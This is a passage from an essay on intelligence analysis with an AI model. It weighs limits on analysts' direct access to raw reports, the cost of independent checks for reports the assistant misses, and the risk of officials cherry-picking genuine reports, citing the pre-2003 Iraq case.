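Security officers have good reason to limit direct access. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year. Opening a store of reports to 500 analysts then creates about a 5% chance of a leak each year, compared with 0.05% for five analysts. That hundredfold difference is a strong argument against letting everyone browse the most sensitive reports.

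It is a weaker argument for letting nobody browse sensitive stores. A few trusted people outside the team that runs the assistant could search each store, read a random sample and compare what they find with the assistant's answers. US agencies may already have suitable people. Under ODNI's 2009 guidance, senior officials on the review boards hold clearances for all information, apart from exceptions the director approves. They may request material for particular staff even when those staff can't discover it themselves. Checking an assistant for omissions would be new work, but it would not require a new group with access to everything.

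For less sensitive stores, a search tool can enforce the same permissions as the assistant and record who opened what. If analysts are allowed to read an agent's report when the assistant cites it, secrecy is not a good reason to stop them from finding it themselves.

### Cost

The daily reading, weekly contact and monthly practice take about 4% of working time. If the assistant saved analysts a quarter of their time, they would still keep more than four-fifths of the saving. In the earlier comparison of reading arrangements, keeping the older methods alongside the assistant reduced the share of relevant reports that nobody saw from 36% to 23%. These routines might not achieve all of that improvement, because analysts in that example kept reading and searching more widely.

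The cost of a separate index is harder for outsiders to estimate, and a small agency may not be able to afford one that covers everything. The agency could start by indexing the material most likely to contain a warning that the assistant would misread, such as reports from human sources and intercepts full of slang. Offices whose answers can be reversed later could reasonably do less.

Analysts may find it hardest to set aside time to read three random reports during a crisis. People outside the crisis team should therefore do some of this reading. Otherwise analysts will tend to lose the second route when a missed report can do the most harm.

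### When officials choose raw reports to suit themselves

Raw reports can also mislead readers. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, critics accused officials in the Pentagon's policy office of selecting reports that linked Iraq with al-Qaeda and presenting them to senior leaders without mentioning the analysts' doubts. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general called the office's work inappropriate, though neither illegal nor unauthorised. Douglas Feith, who had run the office, rejected the criticism and said the staff had been questioning the CIA's conclusions, as policymakers should.

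An official can easily build a false case from genuine reports. If each of 1,000 reports has a 2% chance of seeming to support a false claim, about 20 will. A minister who reads only those 20 will find the case convincing, even after opening every citation, but an analyst who knows the other 980 is much harder to fool.

This is a good reason to treat analysts and policymakers differently. Analysts need direct access because their job is to weigh all the reports, and other analysts review their work. A minister who wants raw intelligence could receive it with the analysts' comments, the strongest contrary evidence and a note of how many reports the sender searched. Israel's reform allowed agencies to send raw intelligence straight to political leaders. This protected them from a single office's filter but also gave them more chances to trust their own reading too much. Bar recalls a prime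 minister asking a senior analyst when the analyst had last had to run a country.

Closing the analysts' second route wouldn't stop an official from cherry-picking reports. The official could ask the assistant for everything that links Iraq with al-Qaeda and have 20 well-cited reports in a minute. Analysts who could still search the collection themselves could find the reports the official left out.
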